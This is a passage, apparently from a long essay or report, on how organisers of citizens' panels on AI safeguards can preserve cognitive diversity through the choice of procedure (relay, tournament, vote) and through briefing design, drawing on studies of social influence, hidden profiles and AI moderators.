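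Duijf applies this to small citizens' assemblies. He thinks the average voter is probably right less than 70% of the time, which corresponds to the top rows of the table. He concludes that, on purely epistemic grounds, organisers should put expertise before diversity.

That conclusion depends heavily on an estimate about voters, and a panel that has heard good evidence might belong further down the table. However, the model assumes that sources err independently, which isn't true of newspapers that rewrite the same press release or chatbots that give nearly the same answer. Seventeen such sources may contain no more evidence than five independent ones, which would take away much of the varied team's advantage. Duijf advises selecting for diversity with "some epistemic guardrails", excluding weak evidence and covering as much of the rest as possible. By this advice, the example panel is better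 off without the variety added by a member who gets her ideas from an unreliable website.

### Fragmented audiences and helpful bots

People may share fewer sources than this discussion suggests. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined news coverage in six countries and found that outlets in different countries prioritized different AI risks, as did left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the United States. Panel members who read different newspapers might therefore arrive with different concerns.

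How much this helps is unclear. The example panel comes from one country, so it lacks the variation between countries. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* also found that centre-left and centre-right outlets gave each category of risk similar prominence. As with worry about AI, members with different concerns may still use the same heuristics.

Chatbots can also broaden a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which groups of four or five discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments after two, five and eight minutes, and each time raised one that nobody had mentioned. When the researchers presented the bot as a moderator, groups averaged 16.2 distinct arguments instead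 of 14.7 in the first experiment, and 17.4 instead of 15.4 in the second. Telling people that the moderator was an AI made no significant difference. In the second experiment, a bot that appeared as an ordinary participant had no significant effect on how many arguments each person raised.

This is good evidence that a language model can help a group notice what it has left out. But the bot drew its new arguments from a survey of 66 experts, so it could offer only what those experts had thought of. In the second experiment, groups moderated by the bot also rated the discussion as less representative.

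*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes another experiment, in which researchers instructed an AI system to write plots as ten different characters and gave the plots to people who were writing stories. Their stories were as varied as those of people who had worked without AI. It seems likely that much of the loss of variety in other experiments came from giving everybody the same kind of help, which is also what fifty members get when they type the same question into the same chatbot.

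### A source check before the briefing

Organisers can find out how much their members' reasoning overlaps before the briefing adds another common source:

1. Give each member the reasoning task described for volunteers (how would she improve a mediocre package?), or reuse her answers if she has already done it. Then ask for two more ideas.
2. Ask where each idea came from. Members should answer in their own words before they see a list of possible sources, because a list that includes films will remind people of films. They should be free to say that they don't know.
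3. Remove the names and the sources, and have two readers group the ideas by line of reasoning. Broad groups work best. When two of Kim and colleagues' team judged whether arguments substantially overlapped, their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.61 when they used four finer categories.
4. Count the distinct lines of reasoning, first among members' first ideas and then among all their ideas. Note what share of members gave the most common one.
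5. Compare members who named a particular source with those who didn't.

The last step needs some care, because ideas are more likely to have a match in a larger group. Kim and colleagues deal with this by working out what share of ideas would be unique in equal-sized samples from each group. If G is the group, dᵢ is the number of other members whose idea matches member i's, and C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b people from a, the unique rate for samples of m people is

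U = (1/|G|) × Σ C(|G| − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1)

Suppose 30 of 50 members got their first idea from a chatbot. Twenty-four of them had the same idea, and the other six each had a different one. Among the 20 members who didn't use a chatbot, 12 formed four groups of three that each shared an idea, and eight each had a different one. In samples of five, the unique rate is 20% for the chatbot users and 77% for the others. This difference doesn't prove that the chatbot is responsible, because people with few ideas of their own may be more likely to ask one. Organisers who need to know could take some spare volunteers and have a random half consult a chatbot before the task.

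What they should do next depends on the pattern:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| First ideas are alike, later ones vary | The common idea comes to mind first. | Keep the panel, and always ask for more than one idea. |
| All ideas are alike, and members name the same source | The source may have crowded out other heuristics. | Give different groups different materials, then repeat the task. |
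| All ideas are alike, but members name different sources | The idea may be obvious, or the sources may copy one another. | Recruit people with other kinds of experience. |
| Ideas vary from the start | There is no sign of a common default. | Proceed. |

If different materials don't produce different ideas, organisers should recruit more widely, from other populations. Adding 50 people from a population in which four in five share a default would raise average coverage only from 43% to about 65%. Adding ten people who each know a different missing heuristic from their work would raise it by 50 percentage points.

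An idea that many members share may also be a good one. If 40 members ask whether anyone can halt a training run, and the package has no rule for that, they have found a real flaw. The panel needs only one member to point it out, so organisers can ask the other 39 to assume it is fixed and look for the next problem.

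## Choose between relay, tournament and vote

When only one member notices a flaw, whether the panel fixes it depends on how members combine their ideas. In Hong and Page's theorem, each solver starts from the best answer so far, so everyone can build on one solver's good idea. The public usually decides by voting, where the same idea counts for one vote.

Suppose the example panel faces a yes-or-no question, and one member knows the answer while the other 49 guess. If they vote, with a coin toss to settle a tie, the majority is right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if nobody knew. If the member who knows explains her answer first and the others recognise that it is right, the panel is right every time.

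### One good idea among 50 members

Now suppose the panel starts from a package under which developers test their own systems, which leaves a 4% chance of catastrophe over ten years. Forty-nine members would add outside testing, which lowers the chance to 3%. Only the fiftieth, a fraud investigator, would think to have the regulator choose and pay the testers as well, which lowers it to 2%. But once the regulator is paying, an accountant on the panel can see how a levy on developers would fund many more tests, lowering the chance to 1.5%. Everyone recognises a better package when somebody explains it.

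| Method | What happens | Chance of catastrophe under the final package |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | The first speaker adds outside testing. The investigator, who speaks 30th, changes who pays. The accountant, who speaks 12th, adds the levy on her second turn. | 1.5% |
| Tournament | The investigator has the best of the 50 proposals in round one. The accountant improves on it in round two, and nobody can in round three. | 1.5% |
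| Single vote on first ideas | Outside testing wins by 49 votes to one. | 3% |

The relay is slow. The accountant's second turn is the 62nd, and the panel can't be sure it has finished until the other 49 members have passed. That makes 111 turns, or 18.5 hours at ten minutes each. If the organisers stop once everybody has spoken, the panel ends up with the 2% package.

The vote fails here because it comes before anyone has heard the investigator. If she explained her package and the panel then voted between it and outside testing alone, her package would win unanimously. The panel would still miss the levy, because the accountant can't think of it until the plan has the regulator paying. So a vote can help during a search, by deciding whether a proposed change is an improvement, but a vote that ends the search prevents the panel from finding ideas that depend on the winning one.

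A tournament takes only three rounds, but somebody has to compare up to 50 proposals in each, and real comparisons contain errors. Suppose 49 members each suggest a different package that deserves 60 points out of 100, and the investigator suggests one that deserves 80. If the panel's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of ten points, her package comes top only about 42% of the time, because at least one of the other 49 will probably score higher by luck. Against four rivals, it would come top about 79% of the time. Organisers should therefore have different people score the leading proposals again before the panel builds on one of them.

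### Relay and tournament on the ring

Hong and Page wrote that their results did not seem to depend on whether solvers worked in relay or in a tournament. But Grim and colleagues found that on smoother rings, a tournament helps random groups more than a relay does if enough different step sizes are available.

On Hong and Page's original ring, the choice has the opposite effect. In *Representation in Models of Epistemic Democracy*, Grim, Bramson and colleagues (2020) compared groups of nine over 1,000 runs. The random group beat the best solvers by 2.2 points in relay but by only 1.4 in a tournament. The random group's average rose from 94.9 in relay to 96.5 in a tournament, but the best solvers' average rose more.

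Grim and colleagues suggest that a tournament does better because it searches more widely. From each starting point, nine random solvers check about 26 different points in a tournament and about 17 in relay. Part of the improvement therefore comes from more searching, which would take more of the panel members' time.

A tournament can also go wrong by choosing the best first idea. In one of their examples, nine solvers have one step size each, from 1 to 9. From point 0, the best point within reach is 7, with a value of 96, so everybody moves there. Nobody can improve on it, because the only higher value, 99, is 13 places away at point 20. A smaller group that has a step of 5 but no step of 7 would go from 0 to 5, 10, 15 and 20, through values of 85, 89, 92 and 99. Similarly, a package that looks good immediately could draw everyone on a panel away from a modest one with more room for improvement.

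### When members misunderstand each other

In all these models, the next solver knows exactly which answer the last one reached. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, removed this assumption. Their solvers report a slightly wrong position on the ring, and in some versions the error grows the more the two solvers communicating differ.

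For example, one solver has steps of 1, 2 and 3, and her neighbour has steps of 10, 1 and 7. Their steps differ by 9, 1 and 4, a total of 14. In the version with a fixed error, the neighbour mishears by half that total, or 7, so if the first solver stops at point 2, the neighbour starts from point 9.

This seriously harms varied teams in relay. Each member starts from a misheard position and passes on her own result with a new error, so the errors build up. Hankins and colleagues found that these teams did worse than the best solvers on every ring they tried, from rugged to smooth. A tournament reduced the harm because it introduces only one error per round, and everybody then searches from the same place.

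The results changed when errors were biased but unrelated to how much members differed. Varied teams then did better in relay, and the best solvers did better in a tournament. This finding is hard to apply to people. In the version with the largest effect, the misheard position follows an exponential distribution whose average is the true position's number. Point 2 is usually misheard by a point or two, and point 1,000 by hundreds. For most of the ring, this is closer to sending the next member to a random point than to mishearing.

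Random restarts could still help a group whose members all get stuck in the same places. Hankins and colleagues think this is why miscommunication sometimes helps the best solvers. In some relay versions, however, miscommunication helped the varied teams more, and the researchers could find no obvious mechanism for that.

The fixed error is the most worrying case for the example panel, because a nurse and a software engineer may well misunderstand each other more than two engineers would. A written draft helps, and organisers can also ask each new drafter to explain the current package in her own words, so that the previous drafter can correct her before she changes anything.

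### Chains against independent solvers

Yahosseini and Moussaïd tested two simpler methods on real people. In a chain, each person takes one turn, starting from the previous person's answer. In the other method, people work independently from the same starting answer and the group takes the best result, which is like stopping a tournament after one round.

In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020), 48 participants tried to find the best setting for ten light bulbs, each on or off, out of 1,024 possible combinations. Each person could switch only three or six of the bulbs, one at a time, and saw the score after every switch. The researchers put them in groups of eight. On the smooth problems, most bulbs could be set almost separately, while on the rugged ones the best setting for a bulb depended on nearly all the others.

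In the experiment, chains beat independent solvers by about 200 points out of a possible 1,000 on smooth problems and lost to them by about 100 on rugged ones, as simulations had predicted. The same 48 people played all the games, so the results are less certain than the number of games suggests. But the pattern makes sense, because everybody's small improvements add up on a smooth problem, whereas on a rugged one a chain carries a single answer forward and can get stuck. Eight separate searches give the group eight chances to find a good answer.

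The chains did worse on rugged problems than the first simulations had predicted. The simulated solvers never accepted a worse answer, but people who tried a switch that lowered the score didn't immediately undo it in 11% of cases. Only the last person's answer counted, so a chain could find a very good setting and then lose it. Yahosseini and Moussaïd note that adding members to a chain can therefore make its result worse.

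A panel can avoid this problem by keeping every version and returning to the best one. The participants could also see the score, which panel members can't. People who have to judge a package's safety for themselves would probably accept worse answers more often.

Variety helped with both methods. Differences in which bulbs members could switch explained about 10% of the variation in the independent groups' results but only about 1% in the chains'. If organisers have recruited people who think differently, this is a small reason to let them work separately at first.

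### Sending ideas or votes to representatives

Fifty people can't easily work as one group, so most panels split into tables and combine the results. How much they lose by splitting up depends on what the tables pass on.

In their work on representation, Grim and colleagues divided nine random solvers into three groups of three. Each group worked out the best point it could reach from every starting point on the ring and gave the list to a representative. The three representatives then searched together using the lists. In relay, they did as well as all nine solvers searching together. In a tournament, they did slightly better, averaging 96.59 instead of 96.45 and scoring higher in all 1,000 runs. Five groups of five gave a similar result.

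The gain is too small to matter in practice, but it is useful that there is no loss. Small groups can also follow a promising route that a large group would abandon, as in the example with a step of 5. However, a representative in the model carries the results of her group's searches from 2,000 starting points, while a real one may remember two or three ideas and prefer her own.

Voting through representatives is less accurate than voting directly. If nine people are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a direct majority vote is right 73.3% of the time. If they vote in three groups of three and each representative casts her group's majority vote, the result is right 71.6% of the time. Five correct voters out of nine can lose if three of them sit in one group and the other two are each outvoted in separate groups. Grim and colleagues prove that a direct vote always does better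 when every voter is equally reliable and right more than half the time, and every group has an odd number of members.

The tables should therefore report proposals and the reasons for them, and leave any vote to the whole panel. In the fraud investigator example, a table of ten that reports only its majority view would report "outside testing" even if she sat there.

### Votes under a common influence

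A final vote can still go wrong if many members copy the same person. In *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, Karge (2025) asks when reducing this copying is better than making members more competent.

Each member may approve as many options as she likes, and the option with the most approvals wins. On average, a member using her own judgment is more likely to approve the right option than any wrong one, by a margin of at least Δp, which measures competence. With probability π, a member ignores her own judgment and copies an opinion leader, such as a columnist, a campaigner or a persuasive briefer. Karge calls a group more diverse if π is lower. This is independence from one influence rather than cognitive diversity, since 50 people with the same heuristic would count as fully diverse if none of them copied the leader.

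The threshold comes from the worst case, where the leader approves a wrong option and not the right one. The members who judge for themselves give the right option a lead of Δp(1 − π), and the followers reduce it by π. This leaves a margin of

M = Δp(1 − π) − π

M is positive only if π is less than Δp/(1 + Δp). With n members and m options, the right option is then guaranteed to win with a probability of at least

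1 − (m − 1)e^(−nM²/2)

For groups of the same size choosing from the same options, a larger M gives a better guarantee. Now compare two ways of improving a group:

1. Raising competence by λ makes the margin (Δp + λ)(1 − π) − π, which is an increase of λ(1 − π).
2. Reducing copying by ε makes it Δp(1 − π + ε) − (π − ε), which is an increase of ε(1 + Δp).

Reducing copying is at least as good when ε(1 + Δp) ≥ λ(1 − π), or

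ε ≥ λ(1 − π)/(1 + Δp)

Suppose members favour the right option by 50 percentage points and copy the leader 20% of the time. A ten-point gain in competence then has the same effect as reducing copying by 0.1 × 0.8/1.5, or about 5.3 points. The formula compares guaranteed minimums, not the groups' actual success rates, so this is weaker evidence for independence than it seems.

The formula guarantees almost nothing for the example panel. With 50 members, eight packages and the figures above, M is 0.2 and the guaranteed minimum is below zero. By a rough calculation, the right package would still win about 95% of the time if each member privately approved it 75% of the time and each wrong package 25% of the time, her approvals were independent of one another, and the leader backed a single wrong package. Either improvement raises M to 0.28, which lifts the guaranteed minimum to only about 1%.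 At that M, the panel would need 127 members for a guarantee of 95%.

The worst case also assumes that the leader is wrong. If she approves only the right package, copying her helps, and the margin becomes Δp(1 − π) + π. Reducing copying from 20% to 14.7% would then lower the margin from 0.60 to about 0.57, while the gain in competence would raise it to 0.68. So organisers can use Karge's threshold to protect a vote against a misleading influence, but not to decide which of two panels would be right more often.

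### Three procedures for a panel

Relay, tournament and vote each have a practical form:

| Procedure | When it suits a question about AI safeguards | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Successive drafting: members revise one text in turn | The main safeguards are settled, and different members can improve different details. | Members prefer an earlier draft to the final one, or the last few drafters undo other people's changes. |
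| Parallel groups with selection: groups write rival packages and the panel builds on the best | Safeguards depend on each other, or nobody knows which general approach is right. | The groups submit nearly identical packages, or the winner changes when other people score them. |
| Final ballot: everyone votes on finished packages | The panel has stopped finding improvements and understands the options. | Members are still suggesting changes when voting starts, or many switch to one person's choice without being able to say why. |

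Parallel groups seem best for starting on AI risk, because some safeguards, such as outside testing and a halting rule, may work only in combination. A group writing a complete package of safeguards is more likely to try the two together than members revising a single draft one change at a time. Successive drafting suits later work, such as deciding who tells the regulator about a failed test and how quickly.

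The example panel could split into five groups of ten, which start from the same package and work separately for a day. Each group would submit its best package and a short list of ideas it hadn't used, so that the fraud investigator's suggestion is kept even if her group prefers something else. All 50 members would then hear the five packages explained, score them privately, and score the top two again. The winner would become the starting point for another day's work. After that, a few members could revise the details in turn, and the whole panel would vote on any disputed change.

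The organisers should number every version and, before the ballot, check whether later changes lost earlier improvements. They could show 20 members the final package and the best earlier one, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which they prefer. If 15 or more prefer the earlier one, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, and the panel should go back to that version or find out what went wrong.

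A final ballot is still worth holding, because it settles the recommendation and shows the government how much members disagree. Approval voting suits it well, since members can vote for a better package without giving up their vote for a good one.

### Why a referendum can't borrow the search result

The diversity-beats-ability theorem doesn't support holding a referendum on AI safeguards, because voters in a referendum don't search for answers. They choose between answers somebody else has written and can't add a better one to the ballot paper. Voting also ends on a fixed day, while the theorem requires the group to continue until nobody can improve on the answer. Most referendums offer only two answers, and Weymark proved that the theorem's assumptions can't all hold in that case.

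The difference between voting and searching grows with the size of the group. On the panel of 50, one member who knew the answer raised the chance of a correct vote from 50% to about 56%. In a referendum where a million other people guess, she would raise it to about 50.04%. She could campaign to persuade others, but campaigns spread the influence of opinion leaders as well as arguments. In Karge's model, if voters privately favour the right option by ten percentage points, then once copying exceeds 9.1%, a leader who backs a wrong option can win the vote, and a larger electorate makes this more likely.

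A referendum may still be a good way to decide, for reasons unrelated to search. Condorcet's theorem supports a large vote if voters are independent and usually right, and a direct vote avoids the loss of accuracy from voting through representatives. People may also have a right to decide which risks they run.

If the government asks a panel to write the package and then puts it to a referendum, the search result could at most support the panel's work, and the vote would need a separate defence. A government that wants millions of people to contribute to the search would have to ask for their proposals before it fixed the referendum question, and allow time for someone to read them.

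## Brief the panel without making it think alike

Whether a panel searches or votes, most of its members will need to learn something about AI first. A briefing can help them tell a strong safeguard from a weak one. But it also gives all 50 people the same examples and often leaves them favouring the same solution, so the panel may judge better but lose the variety it was recruited for.

### How much copying cancels a briefing

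A briefing can make panel members more competent, but it can also make them more likely to copy an opinion leader. Karge's voting model includes both effects, with Δp for members' competence and π for the chance that a member copies the leader. When the leader is wrong, the right option's margin is M = Δp(1 − π) − π.

Suppose that before the briefing Δp is 0.20 and π is 0.10, so M is 0.08. A day with an expert raises Δp to 0.30. If members copy no more than before, M rises to 0.17. But some may start to follow the expert, and M falls back to 0.08 if π reaches about 0.17, the solution to 0.30(1 − π) − π = 0.08. If the briefing taught members more and raised Δp to 0.50, π could reach 0.28 before the gain disappeared.

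On a panel of 50, the difference between 10% and 17% is only three or four people. Karge extends the guarantee to groups in which some members copy more than others, and only the average matters. For example, the average is 17% if forty members copy 5% of the time and one table of ten copies 65% of the time.

The 17% figure comes from comparing guaranteed minimums under approval voting, with independent private judgments and a leader who is always wrong, so it is not a safety limit. With eight packages, the unbriefed panel would need 609 members before its guaranteed minimum rose above zero.

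We can see more clearly what happens to 50 people by calculating their chance of choosing correctly in a vote between two packages. A Δp of 0.20 then means that each member alone is right 60% of the time, and a Δp of 0.30 means 65%.

| Panel of 50 | Panel is right if the leader is right | Panel is right if the leader is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No briefing, 10% copy | 98% | 71% |
| Briefing, 10% copy | over 99% | 89% |
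| Briefing, 17% copy | over 99% | 71% |
| Briefing, 30% copy | over 99% | 26% |

At 30%, the briefing is worthwhile only if the leader is right more than about 96% of the time. The unbriefed panel nearly always succeeds when the leader is right, so the briefing can help only slightly then, but it can do a lot of harm when the leader is wrong.

This changes if members know nothing before the briefing. A panel of fifty people who guess, but copy a leader 10% of the time, is right 76% of the time with a good leader and 24% with a bad one. The briefing helps with either leader, even if it raises copying to 30%. Organisers should therefore worry most about copying when members already do fairly well on a test of recognising better packages.

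Karge's model applies only to the vote. A briefing can also narrow the panel's search, and the loss may be larger there than in the vote, because coverage falls sharply once most members default to the same heuristic.

### Why experiments on social influence disagree

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12, couldn't talk, and earned money for accurate answers. They answered each question five times, and between rounds they saw the group's average, everybody's answers, or nothing.

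Seeing other people's answers made the students' estimates much more alike, and the students became more confident, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. The truth, which had been near the middle of the range of answers, was now closer to the edge, so an official relying on that range would have been more easily misled.

This looks like a strong argument against letting members hear each other, but the students themselves had become more accurate. If errors are squared, the following is always true:

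group's error = average individual error − diversity

Suppose the truth is 10 and two people guess 4 and 14. Their average is 9, so the group's squared error is 1, the average individual squared error is 26 and the diversity is 25. If they see each other's guesses and move to 7 and 11, the group's error is still 1, but the average individual error falls to 5 and the diversity to 4. Whenever diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average.

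*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that the group can improve too. Becker (2018) describes the experiment in detail in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar. They placed most of them in networks of 40. Everyone answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and could revise their own. In decentralised networks everybody had the same number of connections, while in centralised networks one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else.

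| Change after two revisions | Decentralised | Centralised, central person pulls towards the truth | Centralised, central person pulls away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the group's average | −10% | −43% | +19% |
| Error of the group's median | −12% | −48% | +32% |

In the decentralised networks, the spread of answers fell by 43% and individual error by 23%. People who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved by only 3%, and their groups didn't improve at all. The average in the decentralised groups moved towards the truth because accurate people changed their answers less than inaccurate people did.

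Becker thinks that Lorenz and colleagues missed this improvement because their groups were too small. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* argues that the way people's first guesses are distributed also matters. In Zurich, a few enormous guesses pulled the average first guess for the number of murders up to 838, when the answer was 198. Students who moved towards the average they saw could therefore be moving towards a number that was far too high.

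Panel members talk to each other, which the participants in these experiments couldn't do. According to *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), informal discussion works like a centralised network because talkative or persuasive people gain extra influence. A lecture by one expert to all 50 members is even more centralised. Becker's experiment put a person at the centre by chance, whereas organisers choose an expert for her knowledge, so she should pull the panel towards the truth more often. But if she is wrong about a package, nobody else in the room has as much influence to correct the error.

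### What only one member knows

A briefing also affects what members talk about. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people who must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person therefore knows more incriminating facts than exonerating ones, and all three would vote to convict. If they pooled what they knew, they would have three exonerating facts and two incriminating ones.

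Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups are bad at uncovering it. In experiments by Stasser and Titus, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when it was split this way. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises Lu and colleagues' later meta-analysis of 65 such studies, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split. Larger groups talked longer but spent more of that time on what everyone already knew.

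Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose each of ten people has a 20% chance of mentioning any particular thing they know. Something all ten know will come up 89% of the time, but something only one knows will come up 20% of the time. People also prefer to discuss topics everyone can follow. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that a grant panel of specialists from different fields may concentrate on an applicant's track record for this reason. A common briefing adds to what all ten know, which can leave less time for something only one person knows, such as the nurse's point about false alarms.

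Disagreement helps groups make better decisions. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006) describes an experiment in which 135 groups of three chose between four job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate beforehand hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed did better, even when no member had initially preferred the right candidate, mainly because they discussed the choice more intensively. Groups with one dissenter did as well as groups in which all three disagreed.

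Appointing a devil's advocate is an easier substitute. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with one made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more emotional conflict. The benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to uncover. Organisers could also ask each member in turn what she knows that nobody has mentioned, which would probably cause less conflict.

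### Learning and opinion change in Deliberative Polls

Deliberative Polls resemble a lay panel more closely than guessing games do, because participants read briefing papers and discuss the issue. In the first, held in Britain in 1994, about 300 people spent a weekend discussing crime. Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell reported that participants knew more afterwards, and that the share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%.

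Comparing participants' answers before and after the event can't separate the effects of the briefing papers from those of the discussion. Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues separated them in a New Haven poll that covered an airport expansion and a plan for towns to share tax revenue. They randomised which topic participants discussed first, then questioned them halfway through, when half had discussed only the airport and half only revenue sharing. Discussion changed opinions on revenue sharing considerably, but changed opinions on the airport only slightly, because residents had already heard a great deal about it. Most people have thought even less about AI safeguards than about revenue sharing, so discussion may strongly affect their opinions.

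The polls don't seem to make people converge much, though. Luskin, Gaurav Sood and colleagues examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, across 21 polls, and found only a slight tendency for members' attitudes to become more alike. In Zurich, by contrast, people's estimates converged after they saw just a few numbers.

This difference probably has several causes. The Zurich questions had right answers, so another person's number was useful evidence, while many policy attitudes also depend on values. Participants in a Deliberative Poll fill in a private questionnaire at the end and don't have to agree on anything. They also read arguments for more than one side, and a moderator tries to keep anyone from dominating. The example panel has to agree on a recommendation, so it may converge more than these groups did. Because the questionnaires measured attitudes, a group could also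 have kept its full range of opinions while everyone began to look for the same flaws.

### Variety can be temporary

A panel has to converge eventually to recommend anything, so its members' views need to stay varied only until they have explored the alternatives properly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman made this point in a 2010 paper, calling such variety transient diversity. In his model, scientists choose between two methods, try the one that looks better and share their results. If everybody sees every result, a run of unlucky results can make the whole community abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show it is better. If each scientist sees only a few colleagues' results, the community learns more slowly but is more likely to settle on the better method.

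Stubbornness has a similar effect, because scientists with strong initial opinions keep testing an unpopular method longer. But Zollman found that combining stubbornness with limited communication makes things worse, because the community then stays divided for too long.

Baumann and colleagues found something similar in simulations of complex problems. Solvers who were alike did better with few contacts, because a well-connected group quickly copied a mediocre answer and got stuck. Varied solvers, who converged more slowly anyway, did better with many contacts. So organisers who have recruited a varied panel shouldn't keep its members apart for most of the process. However, a panel needs only one good package, and the number of contacts mattered much less when the researchers looked at the group's best answer instead of the average.

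### Five choices about the briefing

Organisers can begin by recording each member's ideas before she hears an expert. This takes about 20 minutes, and they can't do it later, because nobody can reliably say what she would have thought without the briefing. Members should write privately. Becker cites an experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed much less when they exchanged judgments anonymously than when they could see each other. After the briefing, the organisers can give the panel a list of these ideas, without names, so that a member who has forgotten her question about night shifts will find it there.

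Giving each table a different expert helps protect the panel from one expert's mistake. Suppose members copy their expert 30% of the time and are otherwise right 65% of the time. If every table hears the same expert and that expert is wrong, the right package gets 45.5% of the votes on average and will probably lose. If five tables each hear a different expert and four are wrong, it still gets 51.5% on average. This protection disappears if the five experts share a mistake, so they should come from different fields and employers, or from opposing camps.

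But giving tables different materials splits up the information the panel needs. This creates a hidden profile, which groups usually fail to uncover. One remedy is to mix the tables after the briefing, so that each new table has two people from each of the five old ones, and to ask each pair to explain what they heard. For every important fact, each new table then has two people who know it, and the organisers know which facts should come up. Basic material that nobody disputes, such as how developers train a model, can be the same for everyone.

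Members could also choose some of the witnesses, which might bring in a perspective the organisers hadn't considered or would prefer to avoid. People who know little about a field tend to name whoever is famous, so members should choose after they have done some reading. The method of choosing matters too. If 60% of members want the same kind of witness and the panel votes separately on each of five places, that kind wins all five. If the organisers instead draw five members' nominations by lot, the chance of that kind filling all five places is about 7%.

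The order of the material is probably the easiest thing to get right. If an expert explains what a test for dangerous abilities can detect, or who has the legal power to stop a training run, members can use that information to compare any package. If she explains why licensing is the answer, they can simply copy her. Facts and criteria should therefore come first, and advocates of particular packages should speak only after members have tried to improve a package themselves. This order doesn't make a briefing neutral, because an expert who spends an hour on terrorists and five minutes on accidents still directs members' attention to terrorists without recommending anything.

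Finally, the organisers should delay any discussion among all 50 members, because a few confident speakers can influence everyone in it. It would be better to keep a running list of each table's ideas and bring everyone together when an hour's work adds nothing new, rather than at a fixed time.

### AI systems as briefers and mediators

An AI system can answer each member's questions privately and at her own level, which no expert can do for 50 people at once. But if all the members use the same system, it becomes their common leader, and they would tend to miss the rarer arguments, as the models did in the essay comparison by Kim and colleagues.

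Mediation is a different job. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that the whole group might support, predicted how each member would rank them and showed the group the one likely to rank highest overall. Members criticised the statement and the system revised it. The experiments involved 5,734 people, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups often moved towards a shared position afterwards, and the successful statements gave some weight to dissenting views.

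This is good evidence that an AI system can help people find wording they can agree on. The experiments didn't test whether the agreed positions were correct. Early agreement is a danger for a panel that is still looking for better packages, so a mediator like this would be more useful near the end, when the panel has to write its recommendation.

The moderator bot that Vuk and colleagues tested suits the earlier stages better, because it raised arguments that nobody had mentioned. The example panel could give such a bot a list from specialists and the ideas members wrote down before the briefing. The bot could then also remind each table of what its quieter members had written.

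If a system summarises the tables' work for the rest of the panel, the organisers should check what it leaves out. They can take 20 ideas that each came from only one member and count how many are in the summary. If the summary includes every popular idea but only five of those 20, somebody should add the missing ones by hand before the other tables read it.

### Measuring what a briefing costs

To find out whether a briefing was worthwhile, organisers need to measure two things both before and after it. The first is how well members recognise the better of two packages, using the seeded test with 20 pairs each time. The second is how many distinct lines of reasoning members use when they try to improve a mediocre package. Everyone should give the same number of ideas both times, and the readers who group the ideas shouldn't know which ones came before the briefing.

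The second package has to be new, or members will repeat their earlier answers, but it might also be easier to improve than the first. Half the panel can therefore start with one package and half with the other. It also helps to have some spare volunteers do both rounds without a briefing, since people's answers change a little when they repeat a task.

Suppose the panel's score rises from 65% to 78% after the briefing, while its lines of reasoning fall from 16 to 11. Three of the five lost lines might have depended on the false belief that a regulator can already switch off any AI system remotely, in which case the briefing corrected a mistake. The other two might have been the nurse's question about false alarms and the fraud investigator's question about who pays the testers, which the panel still needs. Specialists from opposing camps can judge which lines were worth keeping, and the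 organisers can reintroduce those.

Copying is harder to measure. Among 50 people, chance alone could easily produce the difference between 10% and 17%, and detecting it reliably would take about 370 people in each of two groups. Organisers can still look for large effects by comparing tables that heard different experts. If the experts favour different packages, and eight out of ten members at each table privately rank their own expert's favourite first, the experts are deciding the vote. The organisers should then have the tables exchange experts and rank the packages again before anyone counts the votes.

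## Assess public deliberations on AI against the conditions

Organisers of real panels on AI have mostly recorded whether members changed their opinions and how satisfied they were. They have seldom tested how well members compare safeguards or counted the lines of reasoning members used. But their reports describe the questions, recruitment and procedures, which is enough to check some of the conditions.

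### Two panels chosen by lot

The Belgian government sponsored a panel on AI during its 2024 presidency of the Council of the EU. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes how the organisers wrote to 16,200 random addresses, received 1,170 positive replies and drew 60 names, balanced by language, region, age, sex, origin and socioeconomic situation. They wanted extra young people, and 23 of the 60 were between 16 and 24. The panel met for three weekends.

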